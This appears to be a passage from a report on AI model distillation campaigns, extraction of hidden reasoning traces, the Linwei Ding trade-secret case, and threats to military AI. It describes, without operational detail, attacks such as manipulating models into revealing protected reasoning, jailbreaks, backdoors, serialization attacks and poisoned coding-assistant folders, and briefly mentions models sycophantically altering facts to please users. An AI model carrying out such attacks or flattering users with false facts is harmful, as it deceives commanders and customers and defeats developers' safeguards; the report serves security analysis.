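The most valuable material is often the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. AI companies generally show customers only a summary. Raw traces are much richer training data than final answers because they include abandoned approaches and corrections (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and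 defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

None of this gives the copier the teacher's weights. The copier still has to train a separate model, which will have only some of the teacher's abilities.

### How copying appears in the logs

A single prompt is almost no evidence that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any consultant might write. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

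Investigators therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic found groups that shared payment methods and sent requests in sync, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection. Spreading requests works well because it keeps each account's traffic low. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 690 per account on average. If each account lasted three months, it would average fewer than eight exchanges a day, which is less than many honest customers send.

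Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers bought it from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, US agencies describe similar services, known as "transfer stations", and say copiers automatically switched routes when a provider blocked them. These resellers resemble the "LLM mixers" that run on stolen keys, but Anthropic describes accounts opened under false pretences, so no other customer is billed for their use.

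The mixing also makes the logs harder to interpret, because an analyst has to separate the copier's questions from those of ordinary users. Some of these users may have been students in Shanghai who only wanted a good chatbot.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google blamed attempts to copy its Gemini models on private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. In one campaign, somebody sent over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's own language. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, so Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected Gemini's reasoning traces.

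Anthropic went further eleven days later and accused three Chinese companies by name.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
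| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths. Its 150,000 exchanges could still be useful, since DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes improving smaller models with about 800,000 examples. But if each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 150 million, or about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported using for the first stage of training its V3 model. That might improve particular skills, but nobody could build a leading model from it alone.

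This activity seems to go beyond ordinary testing. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are far more than a comparison should need. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is an odd way to test a model but produces good training data. Other details are consistent with testing. AI companies constantly compare their models with competitors', and grading against set criteria is a normal part of that work. A new release is also an obvious time to run tests, which might explain why MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

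If Anthropic describes its logs accurately, copying is by far the most likely explanation. Outsiders cannot check the description, because Anthropic's account gives totals and conclusions without the underlying metadata. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each attribution and that, in some cases, other companies in the industry saw the same actors.

OpenAI made similar accusations to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports. This supports Anthropic's account, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic reported seven campaigns and attributed them to laboratories based in China, according to Mascellino.

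### Getting at hidden reasoning

Some copiers have tried to extract reasoning that the developer meant to keep hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation that began no later than the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models until the models reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

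In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's service that made such copying easier. The service could compress a long conversation into an encrypted item that the customer couldn't read. Xint found that this item could contain one model's hidden reasoning, and that another OpenAI model given the item would reveal it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, three days before Xint disclosed it, and paid a $6,000 reward.

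In August, a paper called *Stolen Thoughts* had already shown that a weaker model could expose a stronger one's reasoning at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI closed that route but missed the compression feature. Xint showed that somebody with ordinary paid access could have collected the traces, but not that a rival did so. Xint didn't report training a model on the traces it recovered, so their value is unknown.

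OpenAI has since reported much better protection in an internal test, according to O'Shei. In that test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the newer model's rate, 100,000 attempts would yield 200 traces. A determined rival would look for methods that OpenAI's test doesn't include, as Xint did with the August repairs.

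Hiding more of a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for those tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. A company that runs agents on important systems might reasonably prefer a model that is easier to supervise, even if it is also easier to copy.

### Theft, attack or breach of terms

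Lichtenberg (2026) presents the dispute as one about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The accusers use much stronger terms, with Google calling unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms of service, and Anthropic calling it an attack.

Copying a model's ordinary answers is hard to describe as theft, because the copier pays for each one and the developer still has its model. The US Copyright Office holds that text written entirely by a machine has no copyright, which makes the developer's ownership of the answers doubtful. Trade secret law protects information a company keeps secret, which can hardly include text it sells to anyone with an account. The model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, since the developer takes steps to conceal it.

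A breach of terms is much easier to argue, because AI companies' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build competing models. If Anthropic's facts are right, the three companies also used accounts opened under false pretences to get around its ban on commercial use in China, so fraud is a fairer description than theft.

Whether copying a model is an attack depends on how it is done. A firewall or password can't stop a company that asks normal questions from its own account. Google says that distillation typically doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services, the three things that computer security traditionally protects, so it poses little risk to average users. But someone who manipulates a model into revealing text its developer has hidden defeats a security measure, and it makes sense to call that an attack on an AI system.

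AI companies that accuse others of copying their models also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained those models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge in that case had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. That finding gives the accusers little help, though, since a copier could argue that it paid for Claude's answers too.

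The US government has sided with the accusers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April 2026 accusing actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. PC Gamer reports that the White House also plans to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. This is unlikely to worry Chinese laboratories much, according to Lawfare.

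A joint advisory in September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, which is a much weaker charge than saying the government ordered it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development strategy.

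The advisory makes the accusations somewhat more credible, because intelligence agencies can see things that AI companies can't. But it may rest partly on the companies' own logs, and three of its six names were already on Anthropic's list, so it shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier form of the accusation in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. They said R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but the web pages used in its training contained some answers those models had written. Their denial was about OpenAI's models and R1, an older DeepSeek product, so it doesn't address Anthropic's account of the 150,000 exchanges.

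The accusers have a commercial interest in the argument. Chinese models are often much cheaper than American ones, and a customer may think less of a cheap model after hearing that its maker copied a rival's. Anthropic also supports limits on the export of advanced chips to China. It argues that Chinese progress comes "in significant part" from American models, and so does not prove that the limits have failed. Anthropic's logs can show how much its rivals asked Claude, but not how much better their models became as a result. Measuring that would mean training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

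CNAS (2026), an American think tank that does not sell AI models, argues that copying them is a security risk. It worries that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they copy, at a time when AI may soon speed up AI research. Copying could therefore be dangerous even if no law treats it as theft.

Most large organisations face little risk from this kind of copying. An outsider can't query the aircraft parts maker's in-house assistant without first getting into the company. Google's warning applies to organisations that sell access to a specialised model, such as one trained to analyse financial data, because a competitor could query it like any other customer.

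### The trial of Linwei Ding

Employees can take know-how that outsiders could not get by questioning a model, however many questions they asked. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sets out the prosecutors' allegations.

From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The indictment says this helped him evade immediate detection by Google, which had a system to monitor data leaving its network. The government later counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That averages fewer than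 four documents a day, which might not look unusual for an engineer.

In RAND's terms, Ding took know-how rather than a model or its weights. The documents described Google's specialised AI chips, the machines built around them, its network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

The indictment also describes what Ding was doing outside Google:

- In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, showed that he had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares.
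- By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI computing. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".
- In late 2023 he prepared an application to a Chinese government talent programme, which said his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to an international level.

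Google noticed a new set of uploads in December 2023, while Ding was in China. A colleague had been scanning his badge at the office to make him appear present. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and discovered the larger theft, in earlier uploads that its logs had recorded for a year without anyone acting on them.

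Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a jury took three hours to find Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both types of charge covered the same documents but required different proof of motive. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that the foreign government didn't need to have sponsored the theft.

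Timing became the main problem for the prosecution. Ding finished copying the files in spring 2023, but the best evidence that he hoped to work with the Chinese state came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that he had planned this from the start, and that when he downloaded the same files to a personal laptop in December 2023, he was continuing a single crime. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

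On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

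The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum was ten years for each count. The restitution is slightly more than a year's basic salary in the job Rongshu offered him. A sentence like this weakens the main deterrent to insiders, although Ding also lost his career at Google.

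In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). By then Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). A government can impose sanctions without proving anyone's intent to a jury, so they don't revive the espionage charge.

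### Staff who move to a competitor

Most disputes over departing employees are civil lawsuits between companies in the same country. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok model after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. It also alleged that Li had admitted taking files and trying to hide it. Even if the allegations are true, Li could have had any of several motives, including wanting to do well in the new job or to keep a copy of old work.

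A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the case harassment by Musk. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because it described what former employees had done but contained too little about any wrongdoing by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to file a new version.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, made a similar accusation in September 2025. It alleged that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents and tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for a competitor, Mercor. Mercor replied that the employee had old files in a personal account, but that Mercor had never opened them and had no interest in Scale's secrets. The documents were about customers and strategy, so if the allegation is true, the aim was to win business rather than to copy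 a model.

These lawsuits are relevant to the prediction that companies will seldom hire a rival's staff to take files. xAI and Scale AI both allege that a rival did something close to this, but neither allegation is proof, and the court dismissed xAI's case because the link between the employee and the new employer was missing. AI engineers change jobs often, so some will take files whether or not anyone asks them to.

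Criminal cases over related technology don't suggest that penalties are usually severe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal chip design data and was sentenced to time served. He didn't work for an AI company.

### Proving what a copier intended

Logs are much better than trials at showing scale. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across three companies, while Ding's trial lasted 11 days and covered one man. Logs are weaker evidence of intent, but they do provide some. A prompt that asks Claude to write out imagined reasoning shows what its author wanted, much as UNC6508's search terms did. The logs don't show whether a manager ordered the work, whether the company used the answers in a product, or whether anyone in Beijing knew.

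A trial can test such questions because the other side can respond. Ding's lawyers made prosecutors prove his state of mind when he copied the files, and the espionage charges failed on that issue. No one has tested the distillation accusations in a comparable way. Under the standard Chhabria applied, a Chinese company's later dealings with its government wouldn't prove that it had questioned Claude for the government's benefit.

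But Ding was unusually easy to catch. He uploaded files from China while his badge was in use in California, and he pitched his company at a public investor conference. If an insider had copied the same documents and quietly joined an established firm, Google might never have searched its logs. So thieves who reach trial are probably clumsier than those who don't, and more likely to have started their own company.

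The copier's training records would be the most useful evidence about distillation, because they would show how many of Claude's answers, if any, were used to train a model. Anthropic can't see those records. A court could order a company to produce them, but would struggle to enforce the order against a laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai.

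## Defence bodies: official assessments, doctrine and audits

Ding's trial gave the public a detailed record of which files he copied from Google and when. Armed forces rarely release anything similar, so outsiders learn about attacks on military AI mostly from threat assessments, military writing, laws and a few audits. These are good evidence of what governments fear and what rival armies would like to do, but much weaker evidence of what attackers have done.

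### The AI systems that armed forces use

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, runs a website called GenAI.mil where its staff can use commercial chatbots. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By September, about half a million of them were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Officials announced on 31 August that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on the site (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

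Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, suggest targets, guide drones, recognise objects in sensor data and plan supplies. Their contractors use it to write software. An enemy could gain something different from each of these systems by reading its data, misleading it or stopping it.

| System | Reading it | Misleading it | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chatbots | Shows what units are working on and worried about | Gives staff false summaries and advice | Sends staff back to slower methods |
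| Intelligence analysis and targeting support | Shows what the army can see and what it may strike next | Hides real forces, or causes strikes on decoys or friendly troops | Slows decisions, perhaps as an offensive begins |
| Drones and sensors | Shows how to hide from them | Lets vehicles pass unnoticed | Leaves a unit without its view of the battlefield |
| Logistics | Shows where forces are going and what they lack | Sends fuel and spare parts to the wrong place | Delays supplies |
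| Contractors' development systems | Gives away designs, source code and passwords | Puts flaws into software before the army receives it | Delays repairs and upgrades |

*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026), a commentary that links corporate AI to an erosion of discipline, says the two new chatbots on GenAI.mil can handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. A spy can rarely learn much from a single prompt of this kind. But if each power user asked five questions per working day, together they would produce 2.5 million prompts a day. A spy with a copy of these might notice that people at one base had suddenly started asking about cold-weather fuel.

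*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI will help manage how the Pentagon classifies and handles military information. Officials want to fix outdated procedures that they blame for "dysfunction". An enemy who tricked such a system into labelling a secret plan as unclassified might not need to break into a secret network, because far more people could open the plan and it could end up on networks that are easier to enter.

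Targeting systems are harder to reach, but they still depend on outside data. The Pentagon is connecting sensors and troops from all its services through a programme called CJADC2, which will use AI to help commanders decide faster. Finch argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that hostile states will very likely attack the programme's models. Some of those models will need data from less secure networks, so an enemy who can't reach a secret model might still reach the data it learns from. This point about data is sound, but Finch works for a company that sells technology for moving data between such networks, which is a reason to discount the urgency of the warning.

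Misleading a military system could do more harm than stopping it, because the people using it may not realise that anything is wrong. In an essay for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Arif (2025) gives the example of sonar that confuses friendly and hostile ships. Arif also worries that corrupted data could make a government escalate a crisis by accident. Having a person check each result helps, but it gives up some of the speed the military wanted from AI. Arif doesn't describe a real case of an enemy misleading a system in this way.

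The US defence authorisation act for 2026, a yearly law that sets military policy, provides for the armed forces to try commercial AI for tracking and planning supplies, according to the advocacy group ARI. An enemy could learn a lot from such a system, because it would need data on which units are short of ammunition and where the next shipment is going.

Attackers may find it easiest to reach defence bodies through their contractors. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The criminal group TeamPCP has put malicious files in the folders that AI coding assistants use. If a spy did the same to a company that writes drone software, a resulting flaw could reach the army in an ordinary update.

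### Official threat assessments

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, company and infrastructure networks, and described Russia as a persistent and advanced one. They judged that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea will "almost certainly" continue their attacks, a phrase US agencies use for a probability of at least 95%.

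Their discussion of AI is much less specific. The agencies noted that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting, and that such uses carry risks that need careful engineering. They did not mention or predict an attack on a military AI system, either there or in their discussion of cyber threats. A public assessment must leave out secrets, so this omission is weak evidence that nobody is attacking military AI. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) criticises the agencies for understating cyber risks in general.

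The agencies warned that North Korea is making more use of insiders, including IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies with false credentials. Such a worker at a defence contractor might have access to its AI development systems without hacking anything, though the agencies didn't describe a case of this.

In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the spread of AI systems through British technology would "almost certainly" give attackers more to attack, particularly in critical infrastructure with weak security. The centre pointed to prompt injection and supply-chain attacks as ways to get from an AI system into the networks around it. The forecast covers the whole country and doesn't establish that anyone has singled out the armed forces.

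NATO's members warned in their 2021 AI strategy that adversaries may try to exploit flaws in the alliance's AI, but they didn't say how likely this was. They promised to protect the AI from manipulation and sabotage.

In June 2026, a US presidential memo told national security agencies to protect the most advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In the same week, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A government might give an order like the memo's because it has secret intelligence about an attack, or simply because the models are valuable, so the memo is poor evidence of either.

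In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying commercial AI models. This is still the most specific official accusation. The armed forces now use similar models on GenAI.mil, but copying ChatGPT's answers does not show a rival what soldiers ask it.

### Chinese and Russian ideas for defeating an enemy's AI

Chinese military writers openly discuss attacking an enemy's AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is training for what it calls "counter-AI warfare". Its forces are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed false data into an opponent's systems, and overload battlefield computers. Leaders also train their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong.

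Singer and Graham's article in Defense One also summarises a May 2025 piece in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. The piece divides the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. That makes sense because each part can compensate for damage to another. An army that receives false radar data may catch the error by comparing the data with camera images, but only if it has enough computing power left to do so in time.

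Armies publish many ideas that they never adopt, so a newspaper article is weaker evidence of intent than Singer and Graham's description of training. Even so, soldiers hid vehicles from human observers long before AI, and some of that training would be useful against an enemy without AI.

Chinese writers also worry about their own systems. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles. The articles predicted large advantages from AI but also acknowledged the risks of malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by an adversary. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports another of the newspaper's concerns, that models may alter facts to agree with their users. This can badly mislead a commander even when no enemy has interfered with the system.

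The New York Sun's *Communist China Sets Sights on Dominating AI Battlefield* describes Chinese writing in which the decisive work happens before a war starts. In the first phase, already under way, the PLA wants to gain an advantage in data and processing power. Once fighting begins, it hopes to use this advantage to outpace the enemy's algorithms. An army that believed this would have a strong reason to study an opponent's AI in peacetime, mostly by spying.

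*China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the PLA's requests for proposals to identify what the PLA wants to buy. The requests include decision support, better sensors and software that combines data from many sources. China will therefore have more military AI for others to attack. CSET recommends that the United States invest in deception and in ways to counter Chinese sensors, so interest in fooling an enemy's AI isn't limited to China.

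Less information is available on Russian plans to attack AI specifically, but the general idea dates from the Cold War, when Soviet researchers developed the theory of reflexive control. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) describes how an attacker gives an opponent carefully prepared information so that the opponent freely makes the decision the attacker wants. Thomas notes that the target can be a human mind or a computer that makes decisions. An image-recognition model is an obvious candidate, but the theory covers nearly all deception, so it predicts little about which AI systems Russia would choose.

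In 2023, satellite images showed that Russian crews had laid car tyres across the wings of bombers at an air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. If that was the purpose, the tyres were a cheap form of evasion, which fits the prediction that real attackers prefer cheap methods to calculated ones. But the crews may have wanted to protect the aircraft from small drones, and Russia hasn't explained the tyres.

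### Section 1512

Congress responded to such threats with section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists seven threats that the policy must address.

Of these threats, prompt injection, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and data leakage are familiar from attacks on companies. Model tampering includes planting hidden backdoors. Model jailbreaks are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. In a model serialization attack, an attacker hides a program in the file that stores a model, and the program runs when a user loads the file. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model could be vulnerable to this even if it only runs the model offline.

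The threats listed in Section 1512 are almost as relevant to a bank as to an army, and the section suits GenAI.mil much better than it suits a missile. The list doesn't name evasion, which includes attempts to make a drone's camera overlook a tank. The law's wording leaves room for other threats, and the policy must also include standards for protecting systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Congress mentioned data poisoning and insiders in a separate section, 1513, which requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys.

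The rest of the policy must cover security throughout a system's life, the use of recognised industry frameworks, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training. Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon's current practices work. The report had to cover the risks from unauthorised AI software and from models made by companies in "foreign countries of concern", as well as any gaps in the Pentagon's defences.

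It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the policy. In mid-July, a month after the deadline, the public library of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoW CIO) included a guide to managing AI security risks but no document labelled as the section 1512 policy. Some memos in the library require a login with a military identity card, so the policy could have existed without being public. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article from August, describes the report to Congress as still to come.

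Progress on the neighbouring provisions is equally hard to track. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* notes that the June deadline for a progress report on section 1513 had passed. The same law required a high-level AI committee by April. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that at the end of June they found no public material showing whether it existed. They weren't alarmed, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee.

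The delay matters more because the Pentagon is adopting AI so fast. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with the line "speed wins". Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, describes its "30-day AI Model Parity" requirement, which aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within a month of release. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to finish assessing its major AI systems under a common standard until January 2028. A model that staff received in February 2026 could be in use for almost two years before that deadline.

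Speed and security can be compatible, however. Lawfare describes cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down. Speed and security could still conflict if the board treats security checks as barriers.

On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, which was due to begin on 10 November, while it looks for ways to reduce the burden on companies. Section 1513 was supposed to build on that programme. The suspension affects the companies that hold the designs and source code an enemy would want, though it isn't specific to AI.

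Training has had more visible attention. In November, the Pentagon described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). This would help to satisfy section 1512 if the staff learn to defend AI systems, which is a different skill from using AI.

### SABER and the gap in testing

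The Pentagon's security policy for battlefield AI will be of limited use unless it knows how such systems fail under attack. DARPA, its advanced research agency, set up a programme called SABER to find out. According to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), DARPA warns that there is no method for assessing the vulnerability of military AI systems already in service, so nobody knows how serious the risks are.

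In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop methods and tools for such assessments. The company will examine autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. It will combine physical tricks, attacks on models, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare.

The combination is important because laboratory tests usually study one weakness at a time. Researchers might alter a digital picture and feed it straight to a model. The same alteration might fail in the field, where a camera sees its target through dust and from a changing angle, and the vehicle may also have radar. But an enemy also has more options than the researchers did. It could jam the vehicle's satellite navigation so that the vehicle relies more on its camera, then put a misleading pattern where the camera will see it. It could also get into a maintenance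 laptop and replace the model, which would make the misleading pattern unnecessary.

SABER's budget is modest compared with what an enemy could spend. The BAE contract is worth less than half of the $10 million that RAND sets as the upper limit for an operation at OC4, its second-highest level. A state that spent the full amount looking for the same weaknesses would only have to find one that the testers missed. DARPA may award more contracts, which would narrow the gap.

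If SABER finds attacks that work, the Pentagon will have a strong reason to keep them secret.

### Audits

Auditors can see records that the public can't, but published audits deal mainly with management. In November 2024, for example, the DoD Inspector General reported that the Pentagon's AI office was late with both a plan to carry out its AI strategy and a formal AI policy, but these findings don't show whether anyone had attacked a system.

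The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that testers had routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Some systems still used their software's default passwords. The auditors weren't examining AI, but a model installed in one of those systems would have been protected by the same weak passwords.

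The US Army found similar weaknesses in newer battlefield software. In September 2025 an internal memo described an early version of its Next Generation Command and Control network as "very high risk". According to Reuters, the memo said the Army couldn't control who saw what or check what users were doing. The network, which Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building, is supposed to give commanders quick access to data and AI tools, so an intruder could have gained a great deal from it. The Army said it had dealt with the problems, and Anduril said the memo gave an outdated picture of the system. Nobody reported that an enemy had used the weaknesses.

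This memo was leaked early in the software's development, so it is a poor guide to the systems soldiers use now. It is still decent evidence that the Army checks for basic flaws and sometimes finds them.

### Attacks in recent wars

Hackers have repeatedly attacked battlefield software in Ukraine. Delta, for example, is a Ukrainian system that combines battlefield information on a map. In December 2022 the government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had used a compromised Defence Ministry email account to send Delta users malware that stole files and browser data. CERT-UA didn't publicly name a country behind the attack.

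In August 2023, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of malware that infected Android devices used by Ukrainian soldiers and searched them for files, including data from military apps. The agencies linked the malware to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russia's military intelligence service. This is one of the better-documented cases because five governments endorsed the finding and released technical details that others could check.

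Both attacks could have exposed information that armies now feed to AI. Delta has since gained AI that picks out vehicles in drone video. But the attackers wanted files and passwords and used methods that would work against any office, and neither case is a documented attack on a military AI model.

The nearest case in North America is the spying by UNC6508, whose victims included military health institutions. The group isn't known to have accessed a military AI system.

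Enemies can also stop an AI system by destroying the building that houses it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work.

Amazon is a good source for the damage to its own buildings. Fars is close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and has a reason to present a strike on a commercial site as a military one. Neither account establishes that the data centres were running military AI at the time. If Fars described the motive correctly, Iran treated commercial cloud computing as part of its enemy's war effort. The attack would then be a real counterpart to the Chinese idea of attacking computing power, although a drone strike is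 not a cyberattack.

### Activists

Since activists want publicity, they should leave a larger public record than spies, but few of their known attacks involve military AI.

Some activists work closely with governments. In July 2025, sources in Ukrainian military intelligence told news outlets that the service and two volunteer hacker groups had destroyed 47 terabytes of data at Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer. Their stated aim was to disrupt the supply of drones to the Russian army. The figure comes from the attackers, and wartime intelligence services often exaggerate. The reports don't show that the data included AI models, so this is only a possible example of an attack on military AI.

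Attackers described as activists may also be working for a state. US intelligence agencies expect pro-Iranian activists outside Iran to attack American targets, though probably with less technical skill than Iran's own hackers. In March 2026 a group linked to Iran said it had erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company in retaliation for US attacks. The group's link to Iran makes it hard to tell whether it chose the target itself.

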